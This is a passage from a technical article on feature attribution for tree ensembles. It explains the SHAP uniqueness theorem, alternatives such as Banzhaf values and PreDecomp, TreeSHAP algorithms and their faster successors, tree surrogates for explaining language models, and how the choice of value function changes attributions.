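- *Missingness*: if adding feature $i$ never changes the payoff, whatever else is known, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that adding feature $i$ raises the payoff by at least as much as before, for every set of other known features, then $\phi_i$ does not fall.

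Learning of the cough first adds 20 points to the prediction in Model A and 25 in Model B. Learning of it after the fever adds 40 points in Model A and 45 in Model B. Since Cough contributes more in Model B in either order, consistency requires that its attribution not be lower there. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, but its Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25, which violates consistency.

The Shapley value is the only division of the payoffs with all three properties if we also require symmetry, which the theorem omits. Symmetry means that two features that make the same difference to every set must get the same attribution. Without it, a rule that always took Fever before Cough, in any tree, would also have the three properties. Its attributions add up, a feature without effect gets nothing, and Cough rises from 40 in Model A to 45 in Model B. The Saabas method is inconsistent because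 its order changes with the tree. Symmetry is a standard condition in game theory and hard to object to, so omitting it only slightly weakens the case for SHAP values, but consistency alone cannot justify averaging over all orders.

A more serious limit is that the theorem only shows how to divide payoffs that someone has already chosen. It doesn't specify what the model's output should be when a feature is unknown. In the Fever and Cough data the symptoms are independent, so the usual value functions give the same payoffs. In real data features depend on one another, and different value functions lead to different SHAP values, each of them the unique fair division of its own payoffs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function is often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution and conclude that every attribution method depends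 on assumptions. No one has therefore proved that SHAP values are "the only correct explanation".

Requiring local accuracy is also a choice. In Model A, learning of just one symptom raises the expected score by 20, while learning of both raises it by 60. The remaining 20 points come from the combination. Since the attributions have to add up to 60, the Shapley value gives half of this remainder to each symptom. This is reasonable, but someone who sees only "Fever 30, Cough 30" can't tell Model A from a model that adds 30 points for each symptom.

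### Do people divide credit this way?

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether SHAP values match intuition. They recruited 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, without selecting for knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw Model A's tree, presented as a model of disease risk, and learned that a person's risk had risen from 20 to 80 when fever and cough were found. They then divided the 60 points between the two symptoms, entering any numbers they liked. The most common answer was to divide the points equally. A smaller group gave more to Fever, the tree's first split, and fewer still gave more to Cough, as the Saabas method does.

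This is weak evidence for SHAP values in particular. Model A is symmetrical, so anyone who noticed the symmetry or just divided by two would answer 30 and 30. The participants did not divide the score in Model B, where an equal split would have differed from the SHAP values.

A follow-up asked 33 people about a "sickness score" in four small models, with three patients for each. Fever and cough each added 2 points, three of the models added another 6 for some combination of the two, and a third symptom, headache, had no effect. Shapley-based methods matched the participants' consensus in all twelve cases, while the Saabas method differed from it in several. But in every case the patient had neither relevant symptom, only a cough, or both symptoms in a model that treated them alike. Any rule that ignores irrelevant symptoms and splits evenly between interchangeable ones would have done equally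 well. The studies are evidence against the Saabas method, but they establish very little about large models. Nobody has an intuitive answer for how 79 features should share a prediction from 6,765 trees, and matching intuition on a four-leaf tree is no evidence that a doctor would draw the right conclusions from the larger model's attributions.

### Reading attributions in log-odds

In a boosted classifier, the base value and the attributions are normally in log-odds, and the sigmoid function converts only their total to a probability. An attribution of $\phi$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\phi}$, so +0.69 doubles them and −0.69 halves them, regardless of the other attributions. The resulting change in probability also depends on the base value and the other attributions.

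Suppose the base value is −3 in log-odds, a probability of about 5%, and a patient's age contributes +2 and blood pressure +1. The total is 0, a probability of 50%. How much of this 45-point rise comes from blood pressure depends on the order in which the contributions are added. Adding age first raises the probability from 5% to 27%, and blood pressure then adds 23 points. Adding blood pressure first raises the probability by only 7 points, and age then adds 38. In log-odds, blood pressure contributes half as much as age in either order.

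Averaging the two orders would give 30 points for age and 15 for blood pressure, but these are not the SHAP values of the probability either. SHAP values are based on differences between averages over many patients, and converting the average log-odds to a probability does not generally give the average probability. If half the patients have log-odds of −4 and the other half 0, the average log-odds is −2, which converts to 12%, while the average probability is 26%.

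An attribution can change sign when the output is measured in probability instead of log-odds. Suppose a single reference patient supplies the values for unknown features, and adding feature A changes the log-odds from 0 to −1 when feature B is unknown and from 5 to 8 when B is known. In log-odds, the SHAP value of A is the average of −1 and +3, which is +1. In probability, the first change is a fall from 50% to 27% and the second is a rise from 99.3% to 99.97%, so the average is about −11 percentage points. Both values are correct, because A raises the log-odds on average, but the increase occurs where the probability is already close to 100%.

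Lundberg and colleagues confirm that there is no simple, exact way to convert the SHAP values of a total into those of a transformed total. Their method for transformed outputs compares the patient with one background row at a time and uses an approximation for the transformation. The SHAP library offers this for probabilities, but only with the interventional value function, which requires a background dataset. An analyst who stays with log-odds can still report the final probability next to the attributions, as long as readers don't interpret the bars as percentage points.

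### Other ways to divide a prediction

Banzhaf values, one of the alternatives that *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* lists for tree ensembles, use the same payoffs with different weights. They average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{M-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \Big[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big]$$

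With two features, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, so the difference shows up not in Models A and B but in the tree that needs fever, cough and headache. Each symptom adds 10 points when nothing else is known, 20 when either one of the others is known and 40 when both are. The Banzhaf value is the average of 10, 20, 20 and 40, which is 22.5. The three values add up to 67.5, although the prediction is 70 above the base value. The Shapley value gives more weight to the cases where neither or both of the other symptoms are known, so each symptom gets 23.3 and the total is 70. Banzhaf values therefore lack local accuracy, which matters little for ranking features but is awkward when a user expects the bars to add up to the prediction.

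PreDecomp fixes a different weakness of the Saabas method, which arises in boosted trees trained with L2 regularisation, the penalty $\lambda$ on leaf values. The Saabas method needs a value for every node above the leaves, and the penalty leaves two candidates. Software usually uses the average output of the training rows that pass through the node. Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, instead uses the value the node would have if it were a leaf, which under squared error is the sum of its residuals divided by the number of rows plus $\lambda$.

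Suppose four rows have residuals of 6, 0, 0 and 0, a split separates the first row from the rest, and $\lambda$ is 1. Ignoring the learning rate, the leaves have values of 6/2 = 3 and 0. The average output over the four rows is 0.75, but the top node would have the value 6/5 = 1.2 if it were a leaf. For the first row, the usual method therefore credits the split with 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, while PreDecomp credits it with 3 − 1.2 = 1.8.

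The second figure has the advantage of being exactly related to gain. Sun proves that multiplying each training row's PreDecomp attribution by that row's residual and adding up the products gives the feature's gain, apart from constant factors. Here the sum is 1.8 × 6 = 10.8, and the gain (without the factor ½ in XGBoost's formula) is 36/2 − 36/5, also 10.8. The usual attribution would give 13.5. Sun's result extends what Li and colleagues showed for random forests to regularised boosting, and it suggests correcting for noise in the same way, by adding up the products over held-out rows. In Sun's tests on simulated and genomic data, scores of this kind, computed from either PreDecomp or SHAP values, were among the best at separating relevant features from noise.

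PreDecomp also recovers each feature's effect if the true relationship is a sum of separate effects, the features are independent and the data are unlimited. Sun calls this consistency, but it is a statistical property, different from the consistency in the uniqueness theorem. PreDecomp still credits features in the order they appear on the path, and without a penalty it reduces to the Saabas method, so it would make the same mistake in Model B. It is better suited to studying a feature's role in training than to comparing features within one prediction.

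Path-integral methods come from neural networks. The best known, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline row $x'$ to the row $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This fails for trees because their output is constant inside each box and jumps at the thresholds, so the derivative is either zero or undefined. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) credits Generalized Integrated Gradients, a 2019 method by Merrill and colleagues, with extending the approach to such models. The natural extension for a tree is to assign each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses at that point.

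Suppose a tree outputs 80 for patients older than 55 with a blood pressure above 130, and 0 for everyone else. The baseline patient is 40 years old with a blood pressure of 120, and the patient to explain is 70 with a blood pressure of 160. Along the line between them, blood pressure passes 130 a quarter of the way, but the output stays at 0. Age passes 55 halfway, the output jumps to 80, and age gets all 80 points. If the blood pressure threshold were 150 instead, the line would cross it last and blood pressure would get all 80 points. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives 40 to each feature in both cases. Like the Saabas method, the path imposes a single order on the features, but that order depends on the distances to the thresholds rather than the layout of the tree.

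## How does TreeSHAP compute Shapley values without trying every subset?

For the mortality model, applying the Shapley formula directly would require going through 6,765 trees, with up to 16 leaves each, for every one of the 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> subsets of features. At a billion leaves per second, explaining one person's prediction would take about two trillion years. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes the same values in roughly 1.7 million steps, ignoring constant factors. This is possible because each leaf depends on only a few features, and because the algorithm can keep one running total for all subsets of the same size.

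### The output for a partly known patient

The original TreeSHAP uses the path-dependent value function, which needs only the tree and the number of training rows that reached each node. (A separate version, for the interventional value function, takes values for unknown features from a background dataset.) The calculation starts at the top of the tree and works downwards:

- At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that fits the patient's value.
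- At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each branch by its share of the training rows at that node.
- At a leaf, it returns the leaf's value.

Suppose only the patient's cough is known in Model A. The first split is on Fever, which is unknown, so the calculation follows both branches with a weight of one half each. The splits on Cough then lead to 0 in one branch and 80 in the other, so the output is 40.

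One such pass takes time proportional to the number of leaves. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $M$ features, applying the Shapley formula directly therefore takes time proportional to $TL2^M$.

### One leaf at a time

SHAP values add up across trees, and for the same reason TreeSHAP can split each tree into its leaves and explain them separately. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, writes the tree's output for a set $S$ of known features as

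$$f_x(S) = \sum_{v} c_v \prod_{j \in P_v,\ d_j \in S} \mathbb{1}[x \text{ passes } j] \prod_{j \in P_v,\ d_j \notin S} w_j$$

where $c_v$ is the value of leaf $v$, $P_v$ is the set of splits on the path to it, and $d_j$ is the feature used in split $j$. A row passes a split if its value sends it towards the leaf, and $w_j$ is the share of training rows at the split that went that way. Each leaf thus contributes its value times one factor per split: 1 or 0 if the feature is known, and the share $w_j$ if it is not.

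A feature that is not on the path to a leaf never changes that leaf's contribution, so its share of that contribution is zero. It also doesn't affect the shares of the features that are on the path. In a random order of all 79 features, the four on a given path are equally likely to appear in any of their 24 possible orders, wherever the other 75 fall. The calculation for a leaf therefore needs only the features on its path.

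For the mortality model, whose trees have a depth of 4, this leaves at most 16 subsets per leaf, which a computer could try one by one. Deeper trees need a faster method, because a path with 16 different features has 65,536 subsets, and a tree of that depth may have thousands of leaves.

### EXTEND and UNWIND

The remaining saving comes from handling many subsets together. As TreeSHAP moves down a path, it keeps a short list with one entry for each possible subset size, from no known features to all the features on the path. A single total of the shares with which all the subsets reach the current node would not be enough, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size, and subsets of different sizes can't be separated once they are added together. For example, if a path has four features, a feature's contribution has a weight of 1/4 when none of the other three is known, but only 1/12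 for each subset in which exactly one is known.

When the path reaches a new feature, a procedure called EXTEND updates the list. Each subset so far becomes two, one with the new feature unknown and one with it known. For the first, EXTEND keeps the size the same and multiplies the share by $w_j$. For the second, it increases the size by one and multiplies the share by 1 if the row passes the split or 0 if it doesn't. EXTEND also adjusts the weights for the longer path.

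For a patient with both symptoms in Model A, the list for the path to the leaf with value 80 changes as follows, using the version of the procedure in *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020).

| | No feature known | One known | Two known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | |
| After adding Fever | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
| After adding Cough | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The second row is easy to check. Fever is known in half of the cases. When it is unknown, half of the training rows continue towards the leaf, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. When it is known, the patient always continues, which gives 1/2.

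At the leaf, TreeSHAP must average Cough's contribution over the subsets that exclude Cough, but the list now includes it. The UNWIND procedure reverses EXTEND for one feature. Removing Cough restores the entries 1/4 and 1/2, and their sum, 3/4, is the average factor from the rest of the path. Adding Cough to a subset raises Cough's own factor from 1/2 to 1, so its attribution is 3/4 × (1 − 1/2) × 80 = 30. The same calculation gives 30 for Fever, and the other three leaves add nothing because their values are 0.

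UNWIND can remove any feature on the path, because the list doesn't depend on the order in which EXTEND added them. Without UNWIND, the algorithm would have to rebuild the list for each feature.

UNWIND also handles features that appear more than once on a path. Suppose a path requires a blood pressure above 120 and, further down, above 150. The two splits count as one player, because knowing the blood pressure determines the result of both tests. When TreeSHAP reaches the second split, it unwinds the earlier entry, multiplies the shares of the two splits and adds the feature again with the combined share. If half the rows pass the first test and 40% of those pass the second, the combined share is 20%. If the row being explained fails either test, the path's factor for known blood pressure is 0.

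On a path of depth $D$, each call to EXTEND or UNWIND takes up to about $D$ steps, and each leaf needs up to $D$ calls to UNWIND, so the total time is proportional to $TLD^2$. The number of features now affects only the memory that holds the results. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

### A polynomial for each leaf

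Later algorithms replace the list with a polynomial, which makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Let $R_v$ be the contribution of leaf $v$ when nothing is known, which is its value times all the shares on its path. Learning feature $i$ multiplies this contribution by a fixed number $q_i$. If the row passes every split on feature $i$, then $q_i$ is 1 divided by the product of the shares at those splits. If it fails any of them, $q_i$ is 0. The leaf's payoff is then

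$$f_v(S) = R_v \prod_{i \in S} q_i$$

The leaf worth 80 in Model A has $R_v$ = 80 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 20, and each symptom has a multiplier of 2. The formula gives 20 if nothing is known, 40 if one symptom is known and 80 if both are, which matches Model A's payoffs.

To average over all orders, imagine that each feature becomes known at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order is then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ becomes known at time $p$, any other feature is already known with probability $p$. On average, feature $j$ has by then multiplied the contribution by $1 - p + pq_j$. Averaging over all times gives

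$$\phi_i = R_v\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p + p\,q_j)\,dp$$

where the product covers the other features on the path. The idea goes back to Guillermo Owen's work on cooperative games in 1972. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, derive the same integral for any model whose payoffs are products of this kind. In Model A, each symptom gets

$$20 \times (2-1) \times \int_0^1 (1+p)\,dp = 20 \times 1.5 = 30$$

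Model B shows that leaves the patient never reaches can matter too. Its leaf for a cough without fever is worth 10.

| Leaf in Model B | $R_v$ | Multiplier for Fever | Multiplier for Cough | Fever gets | Cough gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms (90) | 22.5 | 2 | 2 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Cough only (10) | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| Total | | | | 30 | 35 |

Before the patient's fever is known, the cough-only leaf counts towards her expected score. Learning of the fever rules that leaf out, so the leaf contributes −3.75 points to Fever's SHAP value. Adding each feature's contributions across the leaves gives SHAP values of 30 and 35, the same as averaging over the two orders.

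Setting $p$ to 1/2 instead of averaging over all values of $p$ gives the Banzhaf value. For the tree that requires fever, cough and headache, $R_v$ is 10 and every multiplier is 2. Each symptom's Shapley value is the integral of $10(1+p)^2$ from 0 to 1, which is 23.3. Its Banzhaf value is the same expression evaluated at $p$ = 1/2, which is 22.5.

### Making it faster

A fraction of a second per prediction is fast enough for a doctor with one patient but slow for a company that scores its whole customer base. In an example from Yang, who worked at LinkedIn, TreeSHAP took as long as 15 hours on a 100-core server to explain a random forest's predictions for 20 million rows. The forest had 400 trees of depth 12. Mitchell and colleagues point out that computing SHAP values can take longer than training the model.

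GPUTreeShap keeps the mathematics of TreeSHAP but rearranges the work for graphics processors, which run the same instruction on many pieces of data at once. It first merges repeated features, so several splits on blood pressure along a path become one permitted range. Since leaves are independent, it then treats each path as a separate task, with one processor thread for each feature on the path. On 10,000 rows, one graphics processor was 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 ordinary processor cores for medium-sized and large models. Small models gained little or nothing, and with one medium-sized model the ordinary cores were faster for fewer than about 180 rows. The threads work in groups of 32, so the algorithm can't handle trees more than 32 levels deep.

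Yang's Fast TreeSHAP reduces the amount of computation and comes in two versions. Version 1 leaves out terms that are always zero. If a patient fails a split on a path, every subset that includes that feature contributes nothing at that leaf, so the list only has to cover the features the patient passes. If the patient passes half the features on average, the list is half as long and needs half as many UNWIND calls, which should cut the time to a quarter. In Yang's tests on random forests, the speed-up was only about 1.5 times for all but the smallest models, probably because other parts of the program took as long as before.

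The totals at a leaf depend only on which features the row passes. A path with $D$ features has $2^D$ possible patterns of passing and failing, so Version 2 computes the totals for all of them in advance and then looks them up, which reduces the time per row from $TLD^2$ to $TLD$. Preparing the table saves time overall once there are more than about $2^{D+1}/D$ rows to explain, which is 205 rows at depth 10 and 2,341 at depth 14. Memory is the limiting factor, because the table for a complete tree takes up 8 MB at depth 10 and 2 GB at depth 14, although real trees of that depth are rarely complete. Yang measured speed-ups of 2 to 3 times for forests of depth 8 and 12, and about 2 times at depth 16 because preparing the table took longer.

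*Linear TreeShap* (2022) achieves $TLD$ without a large table. It describes each leaf by a polynomial in a variable $y$, which for the leaf worth 80 in Model A is

$$20\,(2+y)^2 = 80 + 80y + 20y^2$$

The coefficients are the total payoffs of the subsets with two, one and no known features, so the polynomial holds one number per size, like TreeSHAP's list. The algorithm saves work by adding up the polynomials of many leaves, then extracting the Shapley values for the whole group at once. Paths of different lengths have polynomials of different degrees, so the algorithm first multiplies the lower-degree polynomial by $(1+y)$ until the degrees match. Each multiplication adds an imaginary feature with no effect, which leaves all the Shapley values unchanged.

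The drawback of Linear TreeShap is that rounding errors can make its results inaccurate. It stores each polynomial as its values at several points and later has to recover information about the coefficients from those values. Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that this step uses a matrix that becomes exponentially more sensitive to rounding as trees get deeper. At depth 20, it can magnify relative errors more than 100,000 times. In their experiments, the error of Linear TreeShap was up to 10<sup>15</sup> times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so magnification on that scale can leave hardly any correct digits in the result.

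The original TreeSHAP has a milder form of the problem. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, tested it on increasingly deep trees and found that beyond depth 32 the attributions no longer reliably added up to the prediction. TreeSHAP adds and subtracts large numbers that almost cancel, so rounding errors make up part of the small difference that remains. Few boosted models have trees this deep, so most users won't notice the problem.

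WOODELF, which Nadel and Wettenstein introduced in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), translates the paths of a tree into logical formulas about which features are known, and computes the Shapley values from these formulas. Its reported speed-ups are the largest of all, at 16 to 31 times on CPUs and 24 to 333 times on GPUs, but they apply to interventional SHAP values. To compute these values, earlier methods compare every row with every background row. WOODELF processes the two sets separately, so a thousand rows and a thousand background rows take about two thousand units of work instead of a million. *Woodelf++* (2026) describes a small change to the formulas that gives path-dependent values as well. Wettenstein and colleagues report that, for path-dependent values, WOODELF has the same computational requirements as version 2 of Fast TreeSHAP, including a preparation step that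 grows exponentially with depth.

### Why eight points are enough

TreeGrad-Shap avoids the rounding problem by computing the integral over $p$ directly. It uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method that replaces an integral with a weighted average of the function's values at a few chosen points. With $n$ points, the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2n - 1$. One point, at $p$ = 1/2, is enough for Model A, where 20 × (1 + 1/2) is 30. The tree with three symptoms needs two points, at about 0.21 and 0.79, where $10(1+p)^2$ is 14.7 and 32.0, and the average is 23.3.

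A path with $d$ different features gives a polynomial of degree $d - 1$, so $d/2$ points, rounded up, are always enough. TreeGrad-Shap passes through the tree once for each point, so the total time is again proportional to $TLD$. Rounding errors stay small because every factor $1 - p + pq_j$ is positive, so no large terms cancel.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues published in May 2026, does the same calculation but uses eight points however deep the tree is, which removes the remaining factor of $D$. A fixed number of points also suits modern processors, which can work on several points with a single instruction.

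Eight points give an exact answer for paths with up to 16 different features. Ten of the 12 XGBoost models that Wettenstein and colleagues tested stay within this limit. The other two have paths with up to 18 and 48 features, which would require 9 and 24 points for an exact answer. Eight points give only an approximation for these two models, but there are good reasons to expect it to be close.

XGBoost returns attributions in single precision, which is accurate to about seven digits, so smaller errors don't affect the result. Mohammadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that falls geometrically as points are added and is lower when the multipliers are close to 1. On long paths, the multipliers are usually close to 1 because their product is limited. If a row passes every split on a path, the product is the number of training rows at the top of the tree divided by the number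 in the leaf. In a tree grown on 70,000 equally weighted rows, the product can't exceed 70,000, even if the path has 48 features, so the polynomial is much smoother than its degree suggests.

The experiments support this reasoning. On the model with 48-feature paths, six points gave acceptable accuracy, and using more than eight brought no visible improvement. Wettenstein and colleagues also compared their attributions with those of TreeGrad-Shap, which used up to 26 points, on the nine models that both programs could handle. The largest difference was about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. This is strong evidence for ordinary models, but not a guarantee for every possible tree. Anyone who needs a guarantee can use the bound of Mohammadi and colleagues to calculate in advance how many points a given tolerance requires.

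On ordinary processors, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across all 12 models, with a median of 3.84. On a graphics processor, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap on the 11 models that GPUTreeShap could process. The table lists the times in seconds for 1,000 rows on the four largest models and the deepest one.

| Training data | Trees | Depth | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | GPUTreeShap | Quadrature-TreeSHAP on GPU |
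|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 1,000 | 16 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| California house prices | 1,000 | 16 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Forest cover types | 8,000 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 10,000 | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deepest | 1,000 | 52 | 8.3 | 0.78 | too deep | 0.37 |

For each of the four largest models, the new algorithm ran faster on an ordinary processor than the old one did on a graphics processor, so that speed no longer requires special hardware. At the low end, the speed-up was only 1.06 times for a small house-price model, but both algorithms explained it in about three thousandths of a second, so there was little time to save.

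When the paper came out, XGBoost's developers had merged the CPU version into the library for the release after 3.2.0, while work on the GPU version continued. Versions up to 3.2.0 still use the older algorithm. Users won't need to change their code, because the commands stay the same and the SHAP library calls XGBoost's own routine for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models.

### Trees as stand-ins for other models

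Computing exact Shapley values for trees takes so little compute that researchers now explain other models by fitting trees to them. Yang describes an early method of this kind, MASHAP, which trains an XGBoost model to imitate another model and then applies TreeSHAP to the imitation. The attributions are exact for the imitation, but they may be wrong for the original wherever the two models differ.

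Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct for this difference. Their method, Tree MSR, explains one prediction at a time. It picks random subsets of the features and runs the original model on each, replacing the features outside the subset with values from a reference row. It then trains XGBoost to predict the results from a table with one yes-or-no column per feature, which records whether the feature was in the subset. If $v$ is the original model's output as a function of the subset and $g$ is the output of the trees, then

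$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$$

The method can compute the first term exactly. The second is the Shapley value of the trees' error, which the method estimates from subsets not used to train the trees. A poorer fit leaves a larger error, which makes the result noisier but does not bias it.

Witter and colleagues tested Tree MSR on eight tabular datasets, with 40 runs of the model per feature. Its average squared error was 11 times lower than that of Permutation SHAP, a popular method based on random orders, and 6.5 times lower than that of Kernel SHAP, a popular method based on linear regression. It was also 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method. The advantage varied a lot between datasets. Tree MSR's error was about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the Adult census data, but about 50% higher on a real-estate dataset. On datasets with 30 or more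 features, the model to be explained was itself a random forest, because they could not otherwise have computed the true values, and this probably favours a method based on trees. Tree MSR also needs enough runs to train on, and Kernel SHAP was more accurate with few runs.

Language models are a harder case because a text may have hundreds of words and each run takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat each word or sentence as a feature and replace random selections of them with a placeholder. They record how the language model's output changes and fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. Their experiments used about 4,000 to 16,000 runs of the language model for a text with 256 words.

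The trees have to capture interactions, since the effect of a word often depends on other words. Butler and colleagues argue that boosted trees suit this task because the interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if three words matter in combination, pairs of them usually matter too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, they took the strongest interactions and removed one feature from each. More than 80% of the smaller combinations were also among the strongest. A tree chooses one split at a time, so it finds a combination of three words more easily if one or two of them already have some effect.

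ProxySPEX extracts interactions from the fitted trees with a Fourier transform instead of running TreeSHAP on them. The transform rewrites the trees as a weighted sum of simple terms, one for each combination of features. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on the film reviews and image captions. Simple formulas convert the weights into Shapley or Banzhaf values.

Butler and colleagues evaluated ProxySPEX on four datasets, two of which involved question answering by Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output for 1,000 new selections of words, sentences or image patches. ProxySPEX did about 15 to 25% better than a linear model that gives each feature a single weight. It also matched SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, with about a tenth of the runs. In another experiment, they treated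 a Llama model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, as the features and removed some of them. The pruned model answered more history questions correctly when they used ProxySPEX rather than the linear model to choose which heads to keep.

In simulations, boosted trees did worse when the interactions were not hierarchical, for example when features mattered together but not separately. ProxySPEX has no correction step like Tree MSR's, so errors in the trees carry over into the explanation. Butler and colleagues warn that the interactions may then misrepresent the language model. Users of such stand-ins therefore need to check the fit on new selections before trusting the scores. TreeSHAP does not require this check for an ordinary tree ensemble, because the trees are the model being explained.

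## What should the model be given when a feature is treated as unknown?

A tree ensemble can only score complete rows, so every SHAP value depends on a value function that supplies the output when some features are unknown. Three are in common use, and when features are correlated, choosing a different one can reverse the ranking of features for the same prediction.

### Three answers for one patient

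The interventional value function fills in the unknown features with values from other rows:

$$f_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known features of the row to explain, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds the other features of a randomly chosen row. The random values go in whether or not they fit the known ones. The conditional value function averages only over rows that share the known values:

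$$f_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

At a split on an unknown feature, the path-dependent value function of the original TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of the split's training rows that went down it.

Suppose Model A comes from a hospital where the two symptoms tend to occur together. Of its patients, 40% have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. Each symptom still occurs in half the patients, but 80% of those with a cough also have a fever. The model gives 80 points for both symptoms and 0 otherwise, so the base value is 32.

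If we know only that a patient has a cough, the conditional payoff is 64, because 80% of coughing patients have a fever. The interventional function takes the fever value from a random patient, and half of patients have a fever, so its payoff is 40. The path-dependent payoff is also 40, because the tree splits on Fever first and half the training rows go each way. If we know only that the patient has a fever, the path-dependent function follows the fever branch, where 80% of the rows have a cough, and returns 64.

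| Patient with both symptoms | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, nothing known | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Payoff, fever known | 64 | 40 | 64 |
| Payoff, cough known | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| Payoff, both known | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| SHAP value of Fever | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| SHAP value of Cough | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The symptoms are interchangeable in both the model and the data, but the path-dependent function gives Fever three times as much credit as Cough. In this tree, it matches the conditional function for Fever, the top feature, and the interventional function for Cough, the feature below. A tree with Cough at the top would give 12 to Fever and 36 to Cough, and training does not favor either tree.

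The interventional and conditional values match here only because of the symmetry. A patient with a fever but no cough scores 0. Her interventional values are +4 for the fever and −36 for the missing cough, while her conditional values are +16 and −48. Under the conditional function, knowing about the fever makes a cough likely and raises the expected score to 64, so the missing cough then lowers the score by more.

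### Two trees for the same function

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives an example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are not interchangeable. Only their signs affect the output.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Share of rows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| Positive | Negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| Negative | Positive | 27% | 1 |
| Positive | Positive | 39% | 2 |

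One tree splits first on $X_2$ and the other on $X_1$. They give the same output for every input, and their first splits are almost equally good, leaving variances of 0.160 and 0.158. A slightly different training sample could therefore produce either tree.

For the 27% of rows with a negative $X_1$ and a positive $X_2$, the output is 1, which is 0.74 below the base value. The next table shows how this difference is divided. Its conditional values assume that, once the sign of one feature is known, its magnitude gives no further information about the other feature.

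| Value function | Payoff, $X_1$ known | Payoff, $X_2$ known | SHAP value of $X_1$ | SHAP value of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ at the top | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ at the top | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

With path-dependent values, $X_1$ has the larger effect in one tree and $X_2$ in the other. The SHAP value of $X_1$ minus that of $X_2$ is −0.24 in the first tree and +0.17 in the second. With interventional values, the difference is −0.05 in both. Path-dependent values therefore lack what Filom and colleagues call implementation invariance, the property that models with the same outputs get the same attributions. Interventional and conditional values have this property because they are defined using only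 the model's outputs and the data.

Such distortions cannot be relied on to cancel out across an ensemble's trees, even though the trees have different layouts. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values need not approach the interventional ones, however much data there is. They also trained XGBoost on simulated data with two features that had a correlation of only 0.3. The error of the path-dependent values, measured against the model's true interventional values, did not shrink when the number of rows rose from 500 to 5,000.

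Liu and colleagues then trained XGBoost on 96 real datasets and compared path-dependent weighting with interventional averages over the full background dataset, using importance scores for the separate effects of features and combinations of features. In 33 datasets, path-dependent weighting changed some of the leading scores by more than 30% relative to the interventional averages. The differences were smaller in the other 63, so path-dependent values are often a fair approximation, but a user can't tell from the values alone whether they are.

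### One background row at a time

TreeSHAP computes interventional values by comparing the row to explain with one background row at a time and averaging the results. Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm without a proof, and Laberge and Pequignot (2022) supplied one in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

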